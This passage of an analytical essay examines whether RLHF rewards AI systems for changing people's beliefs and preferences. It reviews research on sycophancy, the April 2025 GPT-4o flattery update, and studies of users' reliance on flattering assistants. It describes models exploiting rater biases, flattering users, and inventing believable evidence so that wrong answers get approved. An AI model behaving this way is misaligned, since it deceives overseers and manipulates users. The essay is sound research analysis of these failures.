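Carroll and colleagues classify standard RLHF differently depending on what counts as a step. If a step is one word or fragment of a word, RLHF resembles final-state scoring, because a rater judges an answer after reading all of it, when the answer may already have affected the judgement. Training can then push a model to win raters over by any available means, such as flattery, an authoritative tone or leaving things out. This comparison assumes that raters return to the same starting state before each answer, and the researchers admit that the comparison stretches the idea of preference change.

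If a step is a whole turn in the conversation, RLHF is myopic, because each episode is a single turn.

These two readings are compatible. An answer can earn reward by changing the rater while they read it, but not from anything that happens after they have chosen. Bob's case under final-state scoring is closer to ordinary RLHF than the three-step version, in which the system accepts a loss and recovers it later.

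Another mismatch is that Bob both scores the system and is influenced by it, whereas an assistant's rater and its user are usually different people. Carroll and colleagues point out in a note that any direct incentive is then to influence the rater, though this may incidentally create incentives to influence the user too. If a deployed assistant makes its users vainer, it has changed people whose opinions were never part of its reward.

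Other ways of collecting feedback would correspond to other cases in the model. If users rated every turn and training added up the ratings, the ratings would reflect each user's current state. A single rating at the end of a long conversation would reflect the user's final state. A developer could also learn a user's preferences once and then train the assistant on long simulated conversations scored by those preferences, which would amount to initial-state scoring. Deciding which case applies to a company that uses human feedback therefore requires knowing who gives the feedback, when they give it and how many turns it covers.

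### Why a frozen reward model cannot change its mind

In the last stage of ordinary RLHF, a reward model usually scores the assistant's answers, with no person involved whom the assistant could influence. Developers keep the reward model's weights fixed during this stage, so the same prompt and answer get the same score at the end of training as at the beginning.

A person who had to read 30,000 flattering replies might develop a taste for flattery or become sick of it. The frozen reward model can't change in either way, because scoring one answer doesn't affect how it scores the next. If it gives too much credit to warmth, the assistant can learn to be warmer, but it can't increase the weight the reward model gives to warmth.

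This does not make the reward model hard to exploit. An answer might include a line such as "most experts now accept this", and the reward model might score it higher for that reason. The line works because of a bias the reward model already had. It can look like persuasion, but it leaves the reward model unchanged for the next answer.

The reward model can also carry over the effects of earlier persuasion. If raters often chose wrong answers because a confident style convinced them, the reward model learns to score confident answers higher. The assistant then earns reward for writing in a way that would have convinced a rater, even though no rater is reading its answers.

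Freezing matters because learning and acting at the same time creates a different problem. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing the paper *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, describes how a system that is still learning its reward can manipulate the learning process, even when that process looks sensible, as when the system starts with an initial guess and updates it on evidence.

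Developers replace reward models between rounds of training, which weakens the argument a little. If the assistant's answers in the first round made raters like praise more, the second round's reward model would score praise higher. But the first round's training would not have rewarded the assistant for that later gain. The gain could shape the assistant's behaviour only if some outer process compared versions of the assistant after the raters had changed, as population-based training did in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues.

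What the ratings measure also matters. Carroll and colleagues consider a recommender that always picks the item with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session, and that its developers regularly retrain on the results. Each choice looks myopic, but if the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining leads to the same policy as far-sighted reinforcement learning, because the predicted watch time already includes what happens later in the session. A rater's choice between two finished answers does not include later events, so repeatedly retraining on such choices does not lengthen the horizon in the same way.

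### Would training still select the behaviour?

A counterfactual test can separate changes in people that training rewards from changes that are side effects. The test is whether training would still select the behaviour if people could not be changed. This generalizes the question that reallyeli asked about extreme political content in the discussion zdgroff started. Running the test in the 2024 model means altering T so that the system's actions no longer affect θ, keeping every reward function the same, and training again. If the behaviour disappears, training was rewarding the change in the person. If it weakens, only part of its reward came from the change. If it stays the same, any change was a side effect.

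If Bob couldn't change, the policy of showing him conspiracy content would disappear under current-state scoring with a horizon of 3, because he would score every exposure at −100. The same is true under final-state scoring with a horizon of 1, so in both cases the system gained by changing him.

Derek's case is the opposite. All the reward comes from his initial state, so the assistant would urge him to become a poet whether or not this changed his mind about poetry. Every optimal policy changes him, which meets the formal definition of an incentive for influence, but the assistant gets no reward from his unhappiness.

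Every best policy also influences Bob when the system is myopic and he has already been influenced. He scores the content at +100 and being left alone at −100, so at each step the system shows him more, which stops him from returning to his natural state. But the system would make the same choice if the content had no effect on him, because it responds only to his current taste.

For assistants, we need to specify which part of the person stays fixed, because an answer might change what a rater believes for ten minutes without changing what the rater wants. It therefore helps to run the test twice, first holding people's wants fixed, and then also holding fixed the beliefs and moods that change while they read.

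Training an assistant against a frozen reward model is close to training it on people who can't be changed, which nobody can do with a commercial assistant. The assistant's answers can't change the reward model, so if the assistant learns to flatter under those conditions, it didn't need to make anyone fonder of flattery to do so.

### Five cases

In the wedding speech example, the rater prefers the answer that calls a dull speech moving. The rater may briefly enjoy reading it, but what they want from an answer can stay the same. Training would select the praise even if nobody's wants could change, because the rater already likes kind answers, so this is fixed-bias exploitation. The user who later receives such praise may come to believe that the speech is good, or even to want more praise, and that could last a long time. But with paid raters and a frozen reward model, neither change increases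 the assistant's reward, so both are side effects.

An answer that persuades a rater of something false works differently, because it changes what the rater believes. Suppose a rater doubts a wrong calculation, but an answer defends it so fluently that the rater stops checking and prefers that answer. The change in belief only has to last until the rater chooses, because that choice determines the reward. Training would select the same answer if the rater's wants were fixed, but the answer would lose its advantage if the rater's beliefs were fixed too. So the influence earns reward within a single answer, even under myopic training. This resembles Russell's mechanism in that the system alters a judge and benefits from the altered judgement. But it doesn't change what the rater wants, and it relies on a weakness for fluent arguments that the rater already had. Influence alone is not the fault,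 since a correct explanation would also change the rater's belief and earn reward for it.

Advice can raise a later rating without changing the person's standards. For example, an assistant tells a user to cut a wedding speech to five minutes. The user is annoyed but does it, the guests laugh, and a week later the user gives the assistant a high rating. The advice mainly changed the speech and the guests' reaction, along with the user's opinion of the advice, which may last for years. The user's goal of giving a speech that people would enjoy stayed the same. Ordinary RLHF does not reward the advice for this later rating, because the rater judges it before anyone acts on it. Training on the rating given a week later would reward it, and would still select the advice even if people's wants were fixed.

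Suppose instead that the assistant urges the user to break off contact with the sister. The user does so, gradually comes to care less about family, and then rates the advice highly. The record again shows advice, action and a high rating. But the rating would have been low if the user's wants had stayed the same, so here the reward comes from the changed preference. A developer cannot tell from the ratings alone which of the two cases has occurred. Carroll and colleagues note that anyone applying their model has to decide what belongs to the person's mind and what belongs to the outside world, and in cases like this the answer depends on that decision.

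A companion chatbot that someone talks to every evening for weeks could change what they want, by making them want its company. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes studies in which people sought more AI companionship over time while enjoying it less. Such a change may last as long as the relationship does, or longer. If training scores single replies, it may select a warm manner simply because raters like warm replies, and would do so even if nobody could become attached. The attachment is then a side effect. If a company trained on return visits over several weeks, the attachment would itself raise the score. Training could then also favour behaviour that increases visits only through attachment, such as an awkward personal question that spoils one evening's conversation but deepens the bond. That behaviour would disappear if people could not become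 attached. If people seek more companionship while enjoying it less, visits could rise as ratings fall, so the choice of which to reward matters a great deal.

Finally, suppose that someone who finds opera dull asks an AI tutor to teach them to love it. They hope for a permanent change in what they enjoy. If training uses ratings from the end of the course, it rewards the tutor for that change, and the boring early lessons may be worthwhile only because the pupil's tastes can change. If those tastes were fixed, training would eliminate the early lessons. (If raters only compare single lessons, they may reward good teaching without any pupil having changed.) So the tutor can work by the same mechanism as the system that influenced Bob. The test identifies how a behaviour earns its reward but doesn't determine whether the behaviour is wrong.

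Carroll and colleagues make a similar point with an AI personal trainer. When Diana is tired, she does not want the trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she is energized she is glad of the nudges. Her example has the same numbers as Bob's, yet many people would approve of the nudges and not of the conspiracy content. Any formula that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases the same way.

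One standard they propose is that the person must prefer the policy to inaction, or at least be indifferent, in every state the person could reach. The opera case meets it if the pupil favours the lessons both before and after taking them. Diana's case does not, because she objects when tired. Consent at the outset is not enough, since Derek wanted to become a poet but was miserable once he became one. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly distinguishes changes that a system should respect, such as those that leave people with well-formed preferences, from changes that it might ignore.

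Doing nothing may also be the wrong comparison for a tutor, since tutors are supposed to change their pupils. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) measures how far a person's preferences move under one policy compared with a chosen baseline, and adds up the differences over time. For education, it suggests a human tutor as the baseline. A successful AI opera tutor changes its pupils compared with no lessons, but its effect might differ little from a good human teacher's. The difference would be larger if, for example, its pupils learned to enjoy opera only with the AI's commentary.

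## Flattery as exploitation of rater bias

The wedding speech example suggests that sycophancy is fixed-bias exploitation, in which an assistant learns to give raters more of the agreeable, kind answers they already like. If this is right, raters should favor agreement, and the reward models that developers build from their choices should score it higher. Agreement should be much less common before training with these reward models and should rise during it. The evidence fits this explanation fairly well, except for the prediction about timing.

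### What raters and reward models favoured in 2023

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave more positive feedback on a poem, an argument or a piece of mathematics if the user claimed to have written it, and more negative feedback if the user said they disliked it. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When the user challenged its answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. These models are long out of date, but the study's search for a cause is still useful.

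The researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset of crowdworkers' choices and had GPT-4 label them on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A simple statistical model using only these labels predicted 71% of the choices correctly, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors that a rater would choose an answer. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, but no feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

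A slight bias toward agreement can decide which answer is preferred when the agreeable answer is persuasive. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and generated answers that endorsed each one, keeping the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the persuasive false answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the user's mistake usually did better, but on the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also favoured the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging answers to somebody else's question and could not look anything up, so some of their mistakes probably came from not knowing which answer was true rather than from liking agreement.

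Optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects. When the researchers drew up to 32 answers from an earlier model and kept the one that scored highest, the selected answers deferred less to users' wrong beliefs and repeated fewer of their mistakes. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, biased feedback and repeated mistakes both increased. The model was already somewhat sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training stages had probably contributed. Sharma and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning would have removed this sycophancy if the reward model had strongly penalized it.

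### Wrong answers that raters approve

Raters can overvalue confidence as well as kindness. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) cite findings that people approve flawed answers that are assertive or long. They then tested whether ordinary training would teach models to exploit such weaknesses without anyone intending it. One small model answered questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and another wrote programs. People with relevant experience had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

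After RLHF, the models were hardly more accurate, but people approved their work 6 to 14 percentage points more often. On the reading task, training with a reward model built for that task raised the share of wrong answers people accepted from 41% to 65%. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 30% to 48%. The trained models invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read but passed the simple tests that people tended to write.

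This would be a case of influencing what raters believe while they read, but not what they want. No rater read the answers during training, because the reward came from a model of human judgements or, for programs, from two simple tests. People saw the results only afterwards, and the tricks worked on them too.

But this experiment is poor evidence of how strongly normal training teaches models to persuade raters of falsehoods. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training setup unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When they corrected these problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They still accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

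### How training amplifies a fixed bias

Shapira and colleagues work out mathematically what happens when training optimizes against a reward that never changes. For a given prompt, let π_base(y) be the probability that the model gives answer *y* before this stage, and let r(y) be the answer's reward. Training looks for new probabilities π(y) that make this quantity as large as possible:

Σ π(y) r(y) − (1/β) Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_base(y))

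The first sum is the average reward. The second is the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which is zero if the probabilities don't change. The number β measures optimization pressure, and a higher β gives the penalty less weight.

At the best solution, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This means that r(y) − (1/β) log(π(y) / π_base(y)) must have the same value for every answer. Rearranging gives

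π(y) = π_base(y) × e^(βr(y)) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(βr) and then rescales.

Suppose a user claims that wedding speeches normally last twenty minutes, and the starting model agrees 30% of the time. Agreeing answers have a reward of 1 and corrections have a reward of 0. With β = 1, the weight on agreement becomes 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82, while the weight on correction stays at 0.7. Agreement then makes up 0.82 / 1.52, or about 54%, of answers. With β = 2, the multiplier is 7.39 and agreement rises to 76%. If corrections had the higher reward by one point instead, agreement would fall to about 14% at β = 1.

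In this derivation, the reward is frozen and no human changes. Agreement rises from 30% to 76% because training exploits a fixed bias more strongly.

The formula also implies that this kind of training only amplifies agreement that already exists. A model that never agreed with the claim before training would still never agree afterward. For a model that agreed 1% of the time, the same one-point lead would raise the rate to 2.7% at β = 1 and 7% at β = 2.

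When answers of the same kind earn different rewards, their average can be misleading. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, a brilliantly supportive one, scores 5, while every correction scores 1. Agreement earns less on average, 0.5 against 1. With β at 0.1, agreement's share of answers falls from 30% to 29%. With β at 1, it rises to 71%, almost all of it brilliantly supportive answers. A developer who checked only the average scores would conclude that the reward discourages agreement, and could still end up with a sycophantic assistant.

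Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that prevents the rise. When the user's claim is false, the developer subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees:

λ = max{0, (1/β) log(m_agree / m_correct)}

m_agree is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and m_correct is the same average over its corrections. In the first example, λ is 1, which cancels the lead and returns agreement to 30%. In the example with the brilliantly supportive answer, λ is about 1.76 at β = 1, even though agreement earns less on average.

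The penalty keeps agreement from rising but does not reduce the original 30%. To apply it, a developer needs to know which claims are false and to detect agreement reliably. Detection is difficult because a model can endorse a claim just by what it leaves out. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty in training, but they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy when a system picked the best of several answers.

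They measured how often agreement scores higher than correction in practice. They took factual questions to which a user had added a wrong suggestion or a challenge, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with public reward models. Correcting answers had the higher average score on most prompts, but agreeing answers did on roughly 30–40%. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers then made sycophancy more common on the prompts where agreement scored higher and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts.

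### Which raters favour agreement

Raters might favour an answer that agrees with the user because it seems more supportive, even if they don't share the user's belief, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training will be more sycophantic when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, because that person's mistakes then affect both the prompt and the rating.

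Bhattacharjee and colleagues, at Meta, measured the preference for agreeable answers in three public datasets. They scored each answer from 0, for a strong challenge to the user, to 6, for explicit validation. They then subtracted the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was less agreeable from the share in which it was more agreeable. The table gives these gaps in percentage points.

| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral claims |
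|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users voting on their own prompts | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Raters mostly prefer agreement when the user is right. The big exception is in Chatbot Arena, where they also prefer agreement with invalid moral or interpersonal claims, such as a user's insistence that it was right to read out their sister's secret. Raters there were judging answers to their own questions, so the result fits the conjecture about shared mistakes, but it supports it only weakly because the datasets differ in many other ways, including what people asked about.

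We can estimate from the overall gaps how large a reward lead these preferences would give agreement. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 28.4% of pairs and less agreeable in 19.8%, so when the answers differed in agreeableness, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time. In a Bradley-Terry reward model, that is a lead of about 0.36 points. The same lead on the false claim about wedding speeches would raise agreement from 30% to 38% at β = 1 and to 47% at β = 2. The gap in Community Alignment would raise it only to 32% at β = 1. These estimates are rough, because the averages include valid claims and the paired answers differ in other ways. But they suggest that ordinary rater bias can noticeably increase sycophancy, and that the size of the increase depends heavily on who the raters are.

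A reward model trained on these choices could also learn a cruder rule than the raters followed. If most users' claims are valid, raters will often choose agreement because the user is right, and the model might learn to reward agreement in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it by training models on the data.

When the evaluator is another AI model, a developer can build in a bias towards agreement through its instructions, without consulting any human rater. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values that seemed likely to cause trouble, they trained one version of a small model with a rubric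 that promoted the value and another with a rubric that promoted its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the first set of rubrics and 36.9% with the second, and it was higher with the first for every one of the 20 values. For 20 randomly chosen values, promoting the value sometimes raised inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a commercial product began on April 24, 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By April 27, OpenAI had decided something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

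In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In a longer account published on May 2, 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, it reported that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

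An invented example shows how a change of weights could do this even if users' tastes stay the same. Suppose corrections lead by one point on the primary signal, while agreement leads by two points on the thumbs signal. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight and the thumbs signal has 10%, corrections lead by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points overall, and the rate of agreement with a false claim falls from 30% to about 18% at β = 1. If the weights are 60% and 40%, agreement leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, and the rate rises from 30% to about 34%.

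OpenAI's account fits exploitation of a fixed rater bias well. People rated single responses, and the company acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable ones. Even if months of use had made some users fonder of praise, training on their ratings would not have rewarded the earlier flattery for causing that change. The diagnosis is still uncertain because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and neither post reports an experiment that removes only the thumbs signal. OpenAI also described its explanation as an early assessment.

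Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because a small group of users liked it in live tests. Those tests tracked usage patterns as well as ratings. A company that repeatedly chose between versions this way would have an outer loop, which could select a version that changed people so that they used it more. One launch within a few weeks is no evidence that this happened. OpenAI has promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily, which might make this kind of selection more likely if the company measures satisfaction in the same people over months.

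### Sycophancy before preference training

If exploitation were the main cause, models should become sycophantic when developers start training on preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three families of open models whose developers had released a version from each training stage. They used three benchmarks, all scored as percentages, with higher scores meaning more sycophancy. The first measures how often a model drops a correct answer about mathematics or medicine when a user argues against it. The second measures how often it sides with a user's stated opinion, where 50% means no leaning either way. The third measures social sycophancy in personal advice, such as validating someone who was in the wrong.

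| Benchmark and model | Pretrained | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping answers, SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Dropping answers, OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Dropping answers, Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions, SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions, OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions, Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
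| Social, SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social, OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social, Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, lowered it in four and left one unchanged, for an average change of about a quarter of a point. By contrast, social sycophancy rose by 27 to 35 points between pretraining and the end of SFT. The largest late rise, in OLMo 3's agreement with opinions, came after preference training. It occurred in the stage that rewards checkable results, where agreeing with somebody's politics should not help.

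Yang and colleagues also measured how strongly the training data evoked a pattern of internal model activity associated with sycophantic answers. The data for SFT and for preference training scored about the same per example in two of the three families. But the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many examples during SFT, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family were all SFT datasets. However, the preferred answers evoked the pattern more strongly than the rejected ones in all three families, which does fit the exploitation account.

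Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that studies disagree about the origin of sycophancy partly because they measure different behaviours. They tested 13 versions of open models from five lineages on multiple-choice questions. In one condition, a claim such as "I think the answer is B" appeared before the question. In another, the user objected after the model answered.

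They also separated how far a claim moves a model from how firmly the model held its answer. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 60% and a wrong one 20%, so the right option leads by log(60/20), or 1.1. A suggestion that shifts the balance by 1.5 towards the wrong option will flip the answer. If later training raises the lead to about 4.6, with probabilities of 95% and 1%, the same shift no longer flips the answer, and the model looks less sycophantic even though the suggestion influences it just as much.

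Measured this way, every pretrained model deferred to a claim in the prompt. A professor's claim shifted their answers more than a claim from a stranger who is usually wrong. Across ten such comparisons on four datasets, the final models ranked the two claims in the same order as their pretrained ancestors in 196 of 200 cases. Much of this may be sensible prediction, because an expert's answer is usually right in ordinary writing. Mentioning an option without endorsing it also had at least half the effect of the professor's claim, so part of the apparent deference is a response to seeing the option's letter.

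Giving way in conversation followed a different pattern. The pretrained models that the researchers could test mostly kept their answers when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Every later version gave up correct answers more often than the pretrained model it was built from. The final models dropped more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6% and 52% of their most firmly held ones. But this behaviour was already present after SFT. Preference training then reduced it in the Tülu 3 lineage, while it kept growing in OLMo 2.

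The evidence on pretrained models is unsettled. Yang and colleagues found that these models dropped correct answers very often, but the models faced repeated rebuttals that included arguments and citations. Pretrained models are also hard to test in conversation because they have not been trained for it. Yao and colleagues had to exclude one because it stopped answering with a letter in the second turn.

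Preference training can increase agreement even when raters don't favour it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that agreement in OLMo 3 emerged at the preference stage. Training on the preferred answers alone produced less than half of the rise, while six other methods that contrast preferred with rejected answers produced at least as large a rise as the original method. Removing up to 60,000 suspect examples made little difference. The data were neutral, and the sycophancy came from the teacher model. A rise at this stage therefore doesn't prove that training exploited a rater's bias, since it may have passed on another model's tendencies.

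### How much is imitation

A model that agrees with users because its example answers do is imitating those answers. This neither exploits a rater's fixed bias to win approval nor changes anyone's preferences.

One objection to the studies of training stages is that they used small open models. Yang and colleagues' models have 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and Yao and colleagues' main experiments used models of 7 to 8 billion. But Yao and colleagues repeated their test of claims in the prompt on models of up to 72 billion and found the same pattern. Size may matter less than the amount and kind of preference training. Leading companies put their models through many more rounds of it, and some use ratings from their own users. Sycophancy increased under those companies' methods both during the training of Claude 2 and in the GPT-4o update.

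Flattery learned by imitation may also originate in earlier exploitation of rater bias. If raters' tastes made one model flattering, a later model can learn to flatter from its answers during SFT, before any reward training. Much of the SFT data for open models comes from frontier models that had been through preference training, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, and OpenAI's example answers come from humans or existing models. This could explain part of the jump during SFT, but nobody knows how much, since people who write helpful example answers may be polite and encouraging without any optimization. Imitation of earlier models also can't easily explain deference in pretrained models, which learned mostly from ordinary text.

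The benchmark scores could understate the effect of preference training too. In the worked example, a one-point lead at β = 1 raised agreement by 24 points, from 30% to 54%. If agreement started at 92%, as SmolLM3's did on opinions after SFT, the same lead would add only about 5 points because there is so little room left. The average can also stay flat while agreement rises on some prompts and falls on others, as the reward measurements by Shapira and colleagues would lead us to expect. But neither point explains why preference training lowered the score as often as it raised it.

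For the small open models, most sycophancy looks like imitation, either direct or inherited. Preference training adds a few points in some cases and removes a few in others. The balance is probably different in commercial assistants, where developers optimize harder and can add signals as direct as a thumbs-up. Exploitation is the best available explanation for the GPT-4o case, because the behaviour worsened noticeably after a single update and OpenAI traces it to a change in the rewards. Reliably separating imitation from exploitation in a commercial assistant would require its developer to release versions from each training stage or repeat the training without the preference signal.

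## Whether flattery changes what people want

An assistant can change its users even if its training never rewarded it for doing so. Suppose an assistant has spent a month telling the user who wrote the twenty-minute wedding speech that everything they write is moving. The user may now believe that they write well. They may be in a good mood after each session, or open the assistant out of habit before every draft. They may also have come to want praise from anyone who reads their work, and to avoid the friend who suggests cuts. Of these changes, only the last is a change in preference, and it counts as one only if it persists.

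Someone who overrated their speech because an AI praised it has a reason to reconsider when the guests yawn. A good mood fades by itself, and a habit weakens when the app is harder to reach. A change in what people want should outlast the disappointing feedback, the mood and the habit, and it should affect what they choose even when they know exactly what they will get.

Surveys often can't distinguish between these changes. Someone who says they would now rather consult an AI than a friend may want something new, or may have learned that an AI is better than they thought at giving them what they always wanted. Similarly, a YouTube viewer can discover a channel that suits their existing tastes.

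Psychologists also distinguish liking, the pleasure people get from an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but a heavy gambler may feel a growing urge to play while enjoying it less. Wanting in this sense is narrower than valuing. A smoker can crave a cigarette and wish the craving were gone, so a stronger urge is only partial evidence that someone's values have changed.

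### One conversation

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three short experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being a person whom readers of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers instructed it to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, a preprint with the same title).

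After these real conversations, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who had talked to the critical version. They were half a point less willing to apologize, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. They also rated the quality of the answers 9% higher and their likelihood of using the model again for similar questions 13% higher. The effects on judgement and willingness to make amends were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had used the critical version apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had used the sycophantic one.

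People who believe they did nothing wrong have little reason to apologize, however much they value the friendship, so a change in belief could make them less willing to repair a conflict without changing what they want. Willingness to use the assistant again is closer to a preference, but people answered that question just after a chatbot had sided with them or condemned them. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version for comparison, and report that people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the 13% difference may therefore reflect people's dislike of criticism.

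In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared GPT-5.4-mini without special instructions to versions told to put accuracy first, to be mildly sycophantic or to be strongly sycophantic. Two hundred people each used one version to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard. They rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the default, which already agreed with users' stated views 72–80% of the time on benchmark tests. They were less satisfied with the accuracy-first version and gave it 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one.

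Participants changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions. But their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accurate version and only 3.6% of those with the default. The instructions changed both the assistant's tone and its willingness to disagree, so people may have objected to its manner. Either way, users seem to already dislike contradiction and want a limited amount of extra flattery, and an assistant could exploit these preferences without changing them.

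### Three weeks of personal advice

A lasting change in wants might take longer than one conversation to develop. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, therefore ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. They randomly assigned participants to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about personal matters in which uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All three assistants used GPT-4o and started each conversation with no memory of earlier ones. A second step removed affirming language from each of the neutral assistant's answers.

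Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek advice from their assistant and from close friends and family. They still favored friends and family, but by 0.37 points less on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic assistant than with the neutral one. This difference was 19% of the typical spread between participants (d = 0.19). If the scores follow a bell curve, a random member of the sycophantic group would lean further towards the AI than a random member of the neutral group about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

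We can infer little about any one user from an effect of this size, but it could matter across hundreds of millions, as Ibrahim and colleagues argue. The average could reflect a slight change in everyone or a large change in a few people. The researchers checked whether the effect was concentrated among people with weaker social ties or more trust in AI advice, and found no sign that it was.

This difference could have arisen without any change in what people wanted. It appeared early and persisted, and the weekly question asked about the particular assistant each person was using, so people may have preferred a supportive assistant to a bland one from the first day. A statistical analysis attributed 59% of the effect to how well people felt the assistant understood them. The survey before the trial asked about AI chatbots in general, so comparing it with the weekly answers can't show how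 much each person changed.

Participants with the sycophantic assistant were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20). They spent as much time with others and did not feel significantly less understood by them. However, they felt only 0.13 points more understood by other people than by the AI, compared with 0.56 points in the neutral group. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that friends and family seem less satisfying when an assistant provides almost as much understanding with less effort.

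If so, the assistant raised the standard by which people judge company, which comes close to a preference change. But the researchers planned this measure as exploratory. They also did not vary the feeling of understanding separately, so they can't establish that it caused the fall in satisfaction. They tested one rival explanation, that a sycophantic assistant makes people think worse of those they are in conflict with. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation did not make participants blame the other person more.

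The trial also found no effect on intellectual humility (d = 0.01) or on how favourably people compared themselves with the average person (d = 0.06). But in an experiment by Rathje and colleagues, which *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarizes, people rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic after talking to agreeable models, and their attitudes became more extreme and certain. The inflated self-image might be short-lived or depend on the subject of the conversation.

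A shorter experiment with 592 people illustrates the difference between a want and a passing state. After one conversation with a sycophantic assistant, participants expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). That feeling may lead someone to skip a conversation with a friend that evening, but it doesn't show that they want fewer such conversations in general.

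In the last experiment, 500 people tried all three kinds of assistant, unlabeled, for three turns each and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People were especially likely to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but not that its advice was the most useful. Since they chose after a few minutes, their choice mostly reflects tastes they already had.

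### Less liking, more wanting

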